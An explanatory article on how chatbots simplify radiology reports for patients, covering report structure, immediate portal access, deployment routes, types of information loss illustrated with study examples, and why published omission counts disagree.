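# Chatbot rewrites of radiology reports for patients: over-simplification, omitted information and the prompts meant to prevent them

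## Radiology reports, the patients who read them and the chatbots that rewrite them

A radiology report is a written account of a medical scan. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading X-rays, CT, MRI and other images, writes it for the doctor who ordered the scan, using terms they both understand. Patients now read these reports too, often within hours of the radiologist signing them, and many understand little of what they read. A large language model (LLM), a system trained on text that writes replies to instructions, can put a report into plain language in seconds. The first studies of ChatGPT, the best-known LLM, on radiology reports date from December 2022 and March 2023. The simplified report is usually far easier to read than the radiologist's original report, but it may omit a finding or describe one so vaguely that the meaning changes. A patient who could not follow the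 original would have trouble noticing such errors.

### The parts of a report

Take an invented case. A 66-year-old woman, a former smoker without symptoms, has her yearly low-dose CT scan to look for lung cancer, and the radiologist writes this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Reason for scan | 66-year-old woman, former smoker. Annual lung cancer screening. No symptoms. |
| Technique | Low-dose CT of the chest without intravenous contrast. |
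| Comparison | Screening CT twelve months earlier. |
| Findings | New 5 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe. No pleural effusion. No enlarged lymph nodes. Heart size normal. 9 mm low-density focus in the liver, too small to characterise, likely a cyst. |
| Impression | 1. New right upper lobe nodule, probably benign. Lung-RADS 3. 2. Liver focus, likely a cyst. |
| Recommendation | Repeat low-dose CT in six months. |

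The reason for the scan sets the question the radiologist has to answer. The technique line records how the staff took the pictures. According to *How to Read Your Chest CT Report*, a patient guide last reviewed in July 2026 on the US radiology societies' website, this line is there for documentation and rarely helps the patient or even the doctor, so a simplified report can omit it without much harm. The comparison line matters more, because it allows the radiologist to call the nodule (a small round spot in the lung) new. The findings describe the chest region by region. The impression summarizes what matters most, and the guide ranks it as the most important part of the report for both patient and doctor. The recommendation, often the last line of the impression, gives the next step.

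Three of the five findings in the example are normal results. Radiologists include these on purpose. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Components of a Radiology Report*, a report should list "pertinent" negative findings, meaning relevant absences, as well as positive ones. Lung cancer tends to spread to nearby lymph nodes, so nodes of normal size make the new nodule a little less worrying, and the ordering doctor wants to know that somebody checked them. If a report doesn't mention a region, the radiologist has usually looked there and found nothing, according to the patient guide, but that is weaker evidence than a stated normal result for someone deciding about treatment.

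Scans often can't establish what a spot is, so radiologists carefully choose phrases such as "likely", "suspicious for" and "cannot exclude" to convey how certain they are. What the doctor does next depends on that wording. In the guide's sample report, a man with a history of lung cancer has a new 2 cm spot in his liver. The radiologist calls it indeterminate, which means that this scan cannot identify it, and recommends an MRI to rule out spread of the cancer. The woman in the invented report also has a spot in her liver, but her radiologist calls it "likely a cyst" and recommends nothing further. Swapping the two descriptions would lead the man to miss an MRI he needs and the woman to have a needless scare and scan.

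Lung-RADS, a formal scale for lung screening, sorts scans into categories 0 (incomplete), 1 (negative), 2 (benign), 3 (probably benign), 4A (suspicious), 4B (very suspicious) and 4X (nodules with further features that raise suspicion of cancer). The American College of Radiology's *Lung RADS 2022* (2022) gives a next step for each category, such as another scan in twelve months for categories 1 and 2, six months for 3 and three months for 4A.

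In the invented example, the word "new" changes when the woman has her next scan. A solid 5 mm nodule that has appeared since her last scan belongs in category 3, so she comes back in six months. If the radiologist had seen the same nodule on her first screening scan, it would have gone into category 2, and she would have come back in a year.

Patients' access to their reports may be changing how radiologists write them. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes the concern that radiologists who expect a patient to read the report will soften it, for instance by recommending referral to a multidisciplinary team meeting instead of writing that cancer is likely. An LLM given such a report can only infer the suspected cancer from the referral.

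### How patients came to see their reports at once

In the United States the change came through the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, whose information-blocking rule applied from April 2021 and was due to extend to all electronic health information in October 2022. Americans already had a right to their records under an older law, HIPAA. *The 21st Century Cures Act and Multiuser Electronic Health Record Access* explains that the new rule did not widen what they could see but eased automatic release through patient portals, the websites and apps on which hospitals show people their records. According to *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals* (Richwine, Steitz and Everson, 2026), the US health department indicated that blanket delays in releasing results would probably count as information blocking, even if no clinician had yet looked at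 the result. Many hospitals then dropped their delays. Many accounts, including that of Alabed and colleagues, say the Act ordered hospitals to release records immediately, but its effect was less direct.

In a 2023 survey cited in *Don't Worry, We'll Call You* (Ross, Salmi and Lin, 2026), 95.7% of patients preferred immediate release of their results, although 16.5% of those with abnormal results said that reading them before a clinician got in touch had made them more worried. *Unsolicited Patient Complaints Following the 21st Century Cures Act Information-Blocking Rule* found no change in the rate of complaints at one institution after the rule took effect. A California law nevertheless appears to bring back some delays. The radiologist Dr Mezrich objected to the law, telling the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that patients who would rather wait for their doctor can already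 do so.

In the UK and the EU, patients have a legal right to see their records under the General Data Protection Regulation, and in the UK they can open their radiology reports in the NHS App, as Alabed and colleagues note. This right does not guarantee quick access, and practice varies. Italy's national electronic health record, set up in 2012 and reformed in 2023, gives patients their radiology reports, but *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports* (2026) reports that use of the record varies markedly between regions.

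*Patient Access of Their Radiology Reports Before and After Implementation* (Pollock, Petty and colleagues, 2024) examined access records for nearly 1.19 million outpatient scans at three campuses of one US health system in 2021 and 2022. Until January 2022 the system held each report back for 36 hours, and patients opened 18.5% of reports before the ordering doctor did. After the delay ended, they opened 44.0% first, and the median time from the finished report to the patient's first look fell from 45 hours to five and a half. The 44% figure is the one readers are most likely to see on this question, and *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (Hardner, 2026) cites it as current. A follow-up at the Mayo Clinic, *Inpatient and Outpatient Radiology Report Access After the 21st Century Cures Act* (Pollock, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), included only people who opened their report within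 a day of its release, and found a median wait of 1.1 hours for the outpatients among them.

Newer figures are higher, but they measure something else. Using a 2024 national survey, Richwine and colleagues found that 58% of US adults who had had a medical test, and 76% of those who used a portal, said they had seen results before hearing from a clinician. A second analysis of the same survey, covered in Medical Economics' *Most patients view test results before hearing from a physician* (2026), gives 68.6% because it counts only adults who were offered online access. Both analyses include blood tests and every other kind of result. They also don't show whether patients saw the results before the doctor did, since a doctor may have read a report days before telephoning. Steitz, Guide and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Friendly Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging Among Adult Outpatients*,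 used access records from 2024 and found that, of the laboratory results patients opened, they opened 69.4% before the clinician did. For imaging alone, 44% is still the figure to use, though it is older and comes from a single health system.

In the national survey, only 66% of early readers said they had understood their results, and what these meant for their care, well or very well. Radiology reports are probably among the harder results to understand. Liz Salmi, who has a malignant brain tumour and co-wrote the article on test anxiety, says in UCHealth's *Can AI translations of medical test results reduce confusion and anxiety* that "most people don't speak radiology". She says the language of her own imaging reports could be confusing, frightening or misleading.

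### How an LLM rewrites a report

To get a simplified report, someone gives the model the original report and a prompt, or instruction. The prompt can be a short request, such as "Explain this to me in simple words", or a page of detailed rules. The model then generates a new text, one word or piece of a word at a time, rather than replacing hard words in the original. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, given the prompt, the report and the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

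The chatbot's choice of words usually involves some chance, so the same report and prompt can produce different texts. For the nodule in the invented report, one run might give: "A small spot, about 5 mm across, has appeared in your right lung since last year. It is probably harmless, but you should have another scan in six months." Another might give: "There is a small spot in your lung. This is most likely nothing to worry about, and your doctor may want to check it again." Both are fluent and kind, and neither contains a false statement, but only the first would let the patient notice that nobody had booked the six-month scan. An operator can reduce the element of chance, which makes repeated runs more alike but not more complete.

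Training favours text that reads like a faithful explanation, and the rewrite usually includes most of the facts in a report. But nothing guarantees that it will include them all. The model doesn't keep a list of the report's facts as it writes, and no step compares the finished text with the original unless someone adds a separate check.

### Three routes to the patient

How much a missing fact matters depends partly on who sees the simplified report before the patient does. If the patient copies the report into a public chatbot, nobody does. Morris Panner, president of the imaging-software company Intelerad, did this with one of his own scans. He told Hardner the answer was that he looked generally fine, with a question or two he might want to ask a doctor. He reasoned that his physician was busy and would probably give a basically healthy patient low priority. Hardner cites OpenAI's count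 of 230 million people a week who ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, but how many of them paste in a radiology report is unknown. The big technology companies now market to these users directly. TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* lists OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare and Microsoft's Copilot Health among the launches of early 2026, alongside Amazon One Medical's Health AI assistant.

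In *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication*, Naidu, Muthyala and colleagues (2026) call patients' direct use of chatbots "largely unevaluated" and exclude it from their review of 49 studies. Researchers in a typical study write the prompt carefully, whereas a worried person at home types whatever comes to mind. Of the 38 studies that Alabed and colleagues gathered, 35 used OpenAI's GPT models, most often GPT-4, which is much older than the models patients use in late 2026. Newer models may well omit less information, but error rates from those studies cannot show whether they do.

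Hospitals can instead have an LLM write a draft and a clinician check it before it goes out. The largest example with published figures is Art, an assistant from Epic, whose record software many US hospitals use. At Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, Art drafts a plain-language note while the clinician reviews laboratory and imaging results, and the clinician can edit it before sending. By September 2026, Art had helped staff write more than 55,000 messages. Memorial Hermann reports that patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages about results when the clinician had started from Art's draft, and that each draft saved the clinician nine seconds on average. These are the health system's own figures, and fewer questions can mean that patients understood the note or that it gave them nothing to ask about. Art also writes a comment on the result, not a full simplified report,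 and the clinician who checks it may not be the radiologist who read the scan. The original report may already be in the portal, so a patient in a hurry can still take it to a chatbot.

In the remaining arrangement, the hospital's own portal supplies the explanation and no clinician reads it first. Epic's patient-facing assistant, Emmie, comes closest to this. It sits inside Epic's MyChart portal and draws on the patient's record. Reid Health launched it on 12 May 2026, the second US health system to do so (Reid Health, 2026). Reid Health's *Meet Emmie* lists help with understanding X-ray, CT and MRI results among the assistant's uses. Community Health Network has also adopted it, according to Epic's *Community Health Network Adopts Emmie, an AI Assistant in MyChart*. Oracle Health, another supplier of hospital records software, announced plain-language explanations in its own portal in September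 2025, using OpenAI's technology (Pennic, 2025, *Oracle Health Adds Conversational AI to Its Patient Portal*).

Emmie answers when a patient asks, so it goes less far than a portal that places an unchecked simplified report beside every original. Trevor Berceau, a research director at Epic, told TechTarget that grounding the answers in the patient's chart makes them more accurate and safer, and a model with access to last year's scan has an advantage over one given only a pasted paragraph. Patients may also trust an explanation more when it appears under the hospital's name. Berceau said that when the conversational version launched in spring 2026, care teams had no access to the transcripts, for privacy reasons. If Emmie left the six-month scan out of its answer, the woman's doctor could not tell from the record.

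## Kinds of loss: omission, over-simplification and changed meaning

The most obvious way for a simplified report to fail is omission, as would happen if Emmie left the six-month scan out of its answer. A rewrite can also describe a finding too vaguely to act on, change it into a different finding, or add something the radiologist never reported. Someone who checks only for missing facts will catch the omitted scan but may miss a sentence that mentions the right organ and gets the disease wrong.

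### The definitions, tried on one finding

An omission is information in the original report that is missing from the simplified one. Over-simplification keeps the finding but words it so generally that it loses a distinction the patient or doctor would act on. An incorrect conversion is a rewording that changes the meaning. An addition, which many papers call a hallucination, is a statement with no basis in the original.

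Jeblick, Schachtner and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT makes medicine easy to swallow*, had ChatGPT rewrite an invented cancer patient's CT report fifteen times, and all four failures happened to a single phrase in it. The phrase was "thyroid struma", meaning a goitre, or enlarged thyroid gland. The study's preprint, *ChatGPT Makes Medicine Easy to Swallow* (2022), includes every rewrite in full. Sorted by the definitions above, they come out like this:

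| What happened to the goitre | Rewrites | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 6 | "your thyroid gland is bigger than normal" |
| Over-simplification | 1 | "thyroid problems" |
| Incorrect conversion | 2 | "infection in their thyroid gland" |
| Addition | 1 | no signs of cancer in the thyroid (and no goitre) |
| Omission | 5 | no mention of the thyroid |

The five omissions do not necessarily matter. This patient had bowel cancer that had spread to the lungs, and the goitre was probably the least important problem. Some papers count only omissions that matter. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, which deals with hospital discharge instructions, counts an omission only if the missing information was clinically important and necessary for safe care. Counting everything that is missing works better for a first pass, because one person can list the omissions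 and another can judge whether they matter.

Many findings have several parts, such as a size, a position and a comparison with the last scan, and a rewrite that keeps only some of them causes a partial loss. In *Translating Radiology Reports into Plain Language Using ChatGPT and GPT-4*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT translate one lung-screening report ten times. The original gave the size and position of five stable nodules. All ten translations mentioned that the nodules had not changed, but none gave these details. Lyu and colleagues labelled these passages "inaccurate", meaning incomplete. Three GPT-4 rewrites in *Assessing the ability of large language models to simplify lumbar spine imaging* similarly left out the level of the spine at which the canal had narrowed, but that paper classed the failure as omission. Readers comparing papers therefore need to check what each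 label covers.

Over-simplification can be hard to distinguish from incorrect conversion. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The ethics of simplification*, had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite hospital reports at 17 reading levels. In one spine report, "spinal cord" became "nerves". That is over-simplification, since the cord is nervous tissue, but pressure on the cord is usually more serious than pressure on a single nerve. In the same rewrite, a slipped bone in the lower back became "another neck bone", which is wrong. Lee and colleagues also found a "transient ischemic attack" rewritten as a "stroke". They class this as overgeneralization, but it seems closer to an incorrect conversion, because a transient attack passes without lasting damage and a patient who reads "stroke" comes away with a different diagnosis.

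Over-simplification and omission also overlap. The spine report described mineral deposits around a neck bone, probably from a crystal disease called CPPD. The rewrite reduced this to "extra bone growth and hardening", which makes the finding vague and omits the probable diagnosis. Lee and colleagues let their categories overlap for cases like this.

Over-simplification may be more common than omission. In *InfoLossQA*, Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024) asked trained linguists to mark the information GPT-4 lost when it simplified 104 abstracts of medical trials. Of the losses they marked, 74.1% were over-simplifications and 25.9% were deletions. One abstract reported that a treatment improved the function of the arm's main artery, but GPT-4 wrote that it could "improve arm function". The proportions may differ for radiology reports, but checking only for deleted facts would have missed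 most of the losses the linguists marked.

### Condensing that loses nothing

A simplified report can leave out a good deal without harm. In a chest CT example from Lyu and colleagues, ChatGPT merged six normal results, covering the lining of the lungs, the heart, its arteries and the lymph nodes, into one sentence without losing anything the patient would need to act on. The sentence begins "The pleura, heart and blood vessels are normal" and ends with the finding that there is no sign of cancer in the lymph nodes.

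Even this sentence slightly overstates the findings. The radiologist reported that the nodes were not enlarged, but nodes of normal size can contain cancer. The radiologist also found no calcium in the heart's arteries, which does not mean that all the blood vessels are normal. The merging was harmless, but the rewording introduced the small overstatements.

Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025), in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, offer a formal way to separate harmless condensing from loss. They break each text into facts, each made of a subject, a relation and an object. Let S be the set of facts in the source, G the facts in the generated text, and I the facts that are important for the intended reader. Then:

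- (S ∩ I) \ G, the important source facts missing from the rewrite, is a loss.
- (S \ I) \ G, the unimportant source facts missing from the rewrite, is harmless summarization.
- (G ∩ I) \ S, the important facts that are new in the rewrite, is clarification.

The last set is needed because good explanations contain things the original did not. In one of Lyu's examples, the radiologist's report mentioned a granuloma, and ChatGPT explained that this is a small area of inflammation and usually no cause for concern. The explanation defines a term and makes no new claim about what the scan showed, so it should not count as a harmful addition.

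Whether an omission counts as a loss depends on I, and Vendeville and colleagues say that its contents depend on the reader and the purpose. In the example of the five stable nodules, a patient who needs to know only that nothing has changed and that the next scan is in a year can do without the measurements, but one who takes the simplified report to a new doctor needs them.

Plain words can preserve a diagnosis if the rewrite makes clear what they refer to. The invented cancer patient had lung metastases, tumours that had spread from the bowel, and many of the rewrites called them "spots". One described "spots on the lungs where the cancer has spread", which keeps the diagnosis. Another described "some spots on your lungs that have gotten smaller", and the radiologist who read it objected that the patient could not tell that these were metastases. The last paragraph of that rewrite did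 mention "the cancer in your lungs", but the patient would have to work out that this meant the spots.

The number of words deleted is a poor measure of the harm. In *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022) graded deletions from 0 (trivial) to 2 (the main idea does not survive). They found that one common type of grade-2 deletion removes a short phrase that frames the whole sentence. Deleting "new" from the invented lung-screening report would be this kind of loss, because the date of the next scan depends on that word.

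Human editors also lose information when they simplify text. Devaraj and colleagues examined news stories that professionals had rewritten for the lowest of several reading levels, and found a grade-2 deletion in 42.9% of the sentence pairs. Software had paired the sentences, so some of the missing material may have been in a neighbouring sentence. Still, because people wrote these texts, the loss comes at least partly from the task of simplifying.

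The kind of error does not determine its severity either. *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models* separates critical errors, which could harm the patient, from formal inaccuracies, which do not affect how the disease is interpreted or treated. Its example of a critical error is a rewrite that changes liver metastases to hepatocellular carcinoma, a cancer that starts in the liver. Both might be described to a patient as "cancer in the liver", but they are different diseases.

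### The Munich study

The study by Jeblick and colleagues at LMU Munich's university hospital is now dated, since it tested the first public version of ChatGPT within three weeks of its release. It still merits a full account because later papers cite it frequently, often for a single percentage.

A radiologist with ten years' experience invented three reports: an MRI of an injured knee, a follow-up MRI of the brain after tumour surgery, and the whole-body CT of the bowel cancer patient. Between 19 and 21 December 2022, the team gave each report to ChatGPT in fifteen new chats with the instruction "Explain this medical report to a child using simple language". They had tried several wordings on other invented text and liked this one best. Fifteen radiologists from the team's hospital, with a median of five years' experience, then each read one rewrite of each report, so each of the 45 rewrites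 had only one reader.

The radiologists rated three statements on a five-point scale. The median answer was "agree" both that the text was correct and that it included the relevant information, and "disagree" that it would lead patients to harmful conclusions. When asked for specifics, the same radiologists marked incorrect passages in 23 rewrites (51%) and listed missing information for 10 (22%) and potentially harmful conclusions for 16 (36%).

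These results conflict less than they seem to, because a reader can find a text broadly right and still underline a phrase in it. Some of the underlined phrases were trivial, such as "wear and tear" for damaged tendons or "head" for brain, so the 51% is not a rate of dangerous errors. The 36% is closer to such a rate, but it is based on what individual radiologists feared a patient might conclude, and no patient read the texts.

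Some errors were serious. In the brain report, the radiologist wrote "DD distant GBM manifestation". DD stands for differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a finding, and GBM is glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. One rewrite told the patient that the mass "is a type of cancer called a glioblastoma". This is an incorrect conversion because it presents a possibility as a fact. One of the radiologists pointed out that the mass could also be radionecrosis, tissue killed by earlier radiotherapy. The published article says that ChatGPT often mistook DD for a final diagnosis, but only one of the 15 rewrites states the glioblastoma as fact. Another says the doctors think the mass is a glioblastoma, and the other 13 use "likely", "probably" or "might".

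The same mass had grown from 12 mm to 22 mm in a short time. One rewrite called it a "small, abnormal growth" that had "gotten bigger". This omitted the measurements, a partial loss, and added "small", a word the radiologist never used for the mass. The rater commented that the mass had "almost doubled" and that this should not be played down. Two other rewrites kept both measurements, so what a patient learned about the tumour would depend on which of the fifteen runs they received.

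Classifying the errors took judgement. The study's team lists "brain does not seem to be damaged" as a hallucination, and a radiologist thought it potentially harmful for a patient with a growing brain mass. But the original report also recorded no evidence of recent ischemia (loss of blood supply). The chatbot's sentence may be a clumsy rendering of that result, which would make it an over-simplification rather than a hallucination.

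The figure for missing information is probably too low, because the radiologists evidently overlooked some omissions even with the original report in front of them. The cancer report noted prominent lymph nodes at the back of the abdomen, unchanged but "in need of further control", which was its only explicit request for follow-up. Seven of the fifteen rewrites in *ChatGPT Makes Medicine Easy to Swallow* leave these nodes out, and none of the seven radiologists who read them listed the nodes as missing. One reader of a brain rewrite did list a missing ischemia result, which was a normal finding, but three others did not mention the same omission.

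Brevity does not explain the losses. The knee report had 222 words, and its rewrites had a median of 414. The other rewrites were also slightly longer than their originals at the median. ChatGPT used much of the space to explain what an MRI is.

The Munich study catalogues how rewrites fail, and its texts are available for anyone to check. Its results can't be used to estimate an error rate for chatbots in general, because it used three invented reports, one early model and a prompt aimed at a child. Alabed and colleagues pooled 13 later and larger sets of results and found a rate of 7.2% for errors of any kind and 0.9% for clinically significant errors, though the second figure comes from only two studies.

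### A liver lesion, sentence by sentence

Lee and colleagues give a shorter example from a real report, rewritten for a US seventh-grade reader. The radiologist's first sentence, "A new 2.7 cm irregular low-density lesion in segment 3 of liver", became "There's a new bump in part 3 of your liver".

The rewrite keeps the word "new" and the position, although "part 3" will mean little to most patients. It omits the size, the irregular outline and the low density, so this is a partial loss of the finding. Density is a matter for the doctor, so omitting it is probably harmless condensing. Omitting the size is harder to justify, since a patient might well want to know how big the lesion is. "Bump" for "lesion" is an over-simplification that leans towards incorrect conversion, because a lesion is any abnormal area of tissue, whereas a bump suggests a swelling, perhaps from a knock.

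The second sentence recommended an MRI or ultrasound of the liver "to differentiate hepatic metastasis or other focal hepatic lesion". The chatbot rewrote this as "The doctor needs more pictures to see what it is". Replacing the two kinds of scan with "more pictures" matters little to the patient, provided that the doctor orders the right one. Replacing the possible diagnoses with "what it is" matters much more, because the radiologist named the possibility that cancer had spread to the liver, and the new wording doesn't distinguish it from harmless ones. As a rewording, this is over-simplification, but someone checking the rewrite against a list of facts would record the metastasis as an omission, as Lee and colleagues do.

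Lee and colleagues argue that a patient with only this version might think the follow-up optional and decline it. The wording doesn't quite support that, because "needs" is, if anything, firmer than a recommendation. A likelier danger is that the patient sees no hurry and doesn't telephone when the appointment fails to arrive. Either way, the patient would agree to the scan or put it off without knowing what it was for. Lee and colleagues did not test how patients read this version.

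### When every sentence is true

The liver rewrite doesn't tell the patient that the radiologist was considering cancer, even though neither of its sentences is false. There is something new in the liver, and the doctor does need more pictures. A checker who asked whether the original supported each sentence would probably pass both, with a minor objection to "bump".

A summary can change the meaning of the original even when it copies the wording exactly. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, studied 16 programs that summarize news articles by copying sentences or parts of sentences unchanged. People who compared 1,600 of the summaries with the articles found at least one problem in 30% of the summaries. One summary of a story about Mount Everest put the deaths of more than 200 climbers next to the words "to clean up the trash", which wrongly implied that they had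 died because of the cleaning. Most of the problems came from broken links between statements, as in this example, or from words like "he" and "that" with nothing to refer to. In 4.9% of the summaries, the links were sound but the text misled in some other way, for instance through a biased choice of what to include.

One of the Munich brain rewrites has a similar fault. It tells the patient that a mass on the right side of the brain is growing, that surgeons once operated on the right side of the brain, and that there is "no new problem in that area". Each statement is true, but the rewrite leaves out that the original report placed the growing mass towards the back and the old operation at the front. Without those two details, the patient may think the reassurance is about the tumour, as the radiologist who read the rewrite feared. Under the definitions, these are two small omissions, but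 they cause harm only because the statements appear together.

Emphasis can do the same. Suppose the woman with the lung nodule reads that her heart is a normal size, that her lymph nodes are not enlarged, that she has no fluid around her lungs, that the spot in her liver is likely a cyst, and that she also has a small lung nodule, probably benign. The radiologist would agree with every statement. But the nodule, the only finding that calls for another scan, comes last in a list of good news, and the text doesn't mention the scan.

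To catch such cases, a reviewer has to compare not only the sentences but also what a patient would conclude from each text about what is wrong, how serious it is and what should happen next. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, breast radiologists and general practitioners reviewed the rewrites before patients saw them and considered 10.5% potentially misleading. A text can be misleading even if every sentence in it is true. Reviewers will differ in these judgments. The linguists who marked losses for Trienes and colleagues had a particular patient in mind, one who could benefit from understanding the trial, but still agreed only moderately on which sentences of the original had lost something. Vendeville and colleagues had five people label the same 104 simplified texts. Their agreement on simplification errors, which include both lost content and overgeneralization,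 was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

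## How missing information is counted, and why the counts disagree

Counts of missing information differ partly because people disagree about what to treat as a loss, and the counting method can make the difference much larger. Lyu and colleagues counted missing information in two ways in one paper, using the same chatbot and prompt, and found 0.08 missing items per rewrite with one method and 4.8 with the other. A reader who sees only one of these figures will conclude either that omissions are rare or that every rewrite has several.

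Studies measure missing information in four main ways. Clinicians can rate the whole rewrite from 1 to 5 for completeness or overall quality. They can read it beside the original report and note each error. They can check it point by point, splitting the original into separate facts and marking whether the rewrite includes each one. Researchers can also use software to score how closely the rewrite resembles another text.

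### What each method can miss

The vaguer of the two rewrites imagined earlier for the woman with the lung nodule reads, "There is a small spot in your lung. This is most likely nothing to worry about, and your doctor may want to check it again." Her radiologist had reported a new 5 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe, probably benign (Lung-RADS 3), and recommended a repeat scan in six months.

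A radiologist rating this for completeness might well give it 4 out of 5, since the nodule, the reassurance and the follow-up are all there in some form. That score wouldn't show that the six months had been left out, and another radiologist might give a 4 because of a different fault. Ratings are quick to collect and easy to average, but they are weak evidence about omissions. *Multidisciplinary attitudes towards LLM-structured oncologic CT reports*, a study of doctors' views on cancer reports that an LLM had put into a fixed format, warns against treating high completeness ratings as proof that nothing was left out. The gap between the Munich radiologists' ratings and their own lists of faults supports this warning.

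When reviewers note errors one by one, somebody else can check their list. In a study of brain and spine reports covered in MGRI Blog's *Using AI to Simplify Neuroradiology Reports Without Losing Accuracy*, two neuroradiologists independently looked for omissions, hallucinations and imprecise wording, and found few errors that mattered clinically. Omissions are harder to list because, as *DocLens* (2023) points out, they don't appear on the page as invented sentences do. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) explain in *OmitEHR* that to find an omission, a checker has to go through the source, decide which facts matter and then look for each of them in the new text.

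How much this hampers human readers is uncertain. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors, but the Munich radiologists overlooked some omissions.

The point-by-point check starts from the original report, so the checker knows what to look for and readers can see which facts were lost. The result depends on how the checker splits the report. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) gives rules for this. Each item states one finding about one body part. The side, size, severity and any comparison with an earlier scan stay inside the item, and words such as "possible" or "cannot exclude" stay exactly as the radiologist wrote them. Under these rules, "New 5 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe" is a single fact, and the vague rewrite conveys it partly.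 The rewrite fully conveys "probably benign", omits the Lung-RADS category and partly conveys the six-month scan. That makes one fact kept, two partly kept and one missing.

This check also misses some problems. A rewrite that mentioned the nodule only at the end of a list of good news would pass on every fact. The check also misses added information unless someone traces each statement in the rewrite back to the original. It is slow as well, since at 25 facts per report, Lyu's 138 rewrites would have needed 3,450 separate judgments.

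Software can score thousands of rewrites in minutes. ROUGE, a family of scores common in research on summaries, measures how many words or word sequences a text shares with a reference, the version researchers treat as correct. If the reference is "You should have another scan in six months," the sentence "You should have another scan in six years" shares seven of its eight words and scores 0.875 on the simplest version of ROUGE. "Please come back for a repeat CT in half a year" gives the right advice but scores 0.125 because it shares only the word "in".

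BERTScore, a newer alternative, compares numerical representations of words, so synonyms count as partial matches. In *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, Deutsch and Roth (2020) examined which words ROUGE and BERTScore match. They concluded that high scores mostly show that two texts discuss the same topics, not that they contain the same information. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, also finds that ROUGE and similar scores miss clinically dangerous errors. According to *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, neither such scores nor LLM judges can reliably identify factual errors.

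Some evidence supports these scores. In *Clinical Text Summarization*, an overlap score called BLEU tracked physicians' preferences for completeness better than the other scores did. But the paper's explanation is that longer texts have more words that can overlap with the reference, and that BLEU penalises texts shorter than the reference. A rewrite padded with an account of how MRI works could therefore score higher without including more of the report's findings.

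A similarity score also requires a good plain-language version for comparison, and a report may have several. In a Universidad Carlos III de Madrid study, described in healthcare-in-europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026), specialists in accessible writing produced three independent plain versions of each of 50 medical reports. A chatbot's rewrite might score well against one version and badly against another. The team tested models from four families and found over-simplification in all of them, but the article gives no counts. It defines over-simplification as removing key clinical details, which counts as omission here. The study used general medical reports, not radiology reports.

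### Lyu's two counts

In February 2023, Lyu and colleagues had ChatGPT translate 62 lung-screening CT reports and 76 brain MRI reports into "plain language that is easy to understand". Two radiologists, with 21 and 8 years' experience, noted each place where information was missing or wrong and gave each translation an overall score from 1 to 5. The paper gives averages, and multiplying them by the number of reports recovers the totals:

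| | Rewrites | Missing per rewrite | Missing in all | Wrong per rewrite | Wrong in all | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT | 62 | 0.097 | 6 | 0.032 | 2 | 4.645 |
| Brain MRI | 76 | 0.066 | 5 | 0.092 | 7 | 3.961 |
| Both | 138 | 0.080 | 11 | 0.065 | 9 | 4.268 |

The 0.08 therefore stands for 11 missing items in 138 rewrites. (The paper's conclusion gives 0.097 as the overall average, but that is the chest CT figure.)

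The two radiologists' scores don't match their own error notes well. Only 52% of the rewrites scored 5, so about 66 scored lower. The radiologists noted just 20 faults, so at least 46 rewrites lost marks without any recorded fault. The brain rewrites also had fewer missing items than the chest ones but scored lower, so the overall score did not mainly measure completeness.

The other count uses the ten translations of a single chest CT report mentioned earlier, which ChatGPT wrote from the same prompt. The team split the original into 25 facts and marked each fact in each translation, which gives 250 marks:

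| Mark | Number | Share of 250 | Per rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully conveyed | 138 | 55.2% | 13.8 |
| Partly conveyed | 62 | 24.8% | 6.2 |
| Missing | 48 | 19.2% | 4.8 |
| Wrong | 2 | 0.8% | 0.2 |

If the 62 chest CT rewrites had lacked an average of 4.8 facts each, they would have lacked about 300 in total, but the radiologists who read them noted six.

### Explaining the gap

Lyu and colleagues do not explain why the two figures differ, so any explanation is an inference from their published marks. The model and the prompt were the same for both figures, so neither can be the cause.

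The report chosen for the ten translations may have been unusual. It listed five separate nodules, and none of the translations kept their details. But it belonged to Lung-RADS category 2, like 35 of the 62 chest reports, and came from the same screening protocol. It would have to be an extreme outlier to explain a fifty-fold gap by itself.

The kinds of fact on the list probably explain more. The point-by-point check gave the date of the scan the same weight as the state of the lymph nodes. Removing facts from the list in order of how easily a radiologist might forgive their absence gives this:

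| Facts set aside | Missing facts left in ten rewrites | Per rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 4.8 |
| Scan date, date of the earlier scan, absence of contrast | 28 | 2.8 |
| Also the closing line on the largest nodule, which repeats an earlier finding | 20 | 2.0 |
| Also "no new nodules" | 11 | 1.1 |
| Also minor hardening of the aorta | 2 | 0.2 |

The two omissions that remain under the most lenient count are both of "no adenopathy", the normal result for the lymph nodes. Two omissions in ten rewrites is a rate of 0.2 per rewrite, only about twice the 0.097 that the radiologists noted for chest CT. Lenient counting could therefore explain most of the gap, even if the radiologists overlooked nothing. All ten rewrites also kept the Lung-RADS category and the instruction to return in twelve months, so someone who cared only about the patient's next step would have found nothing missing.

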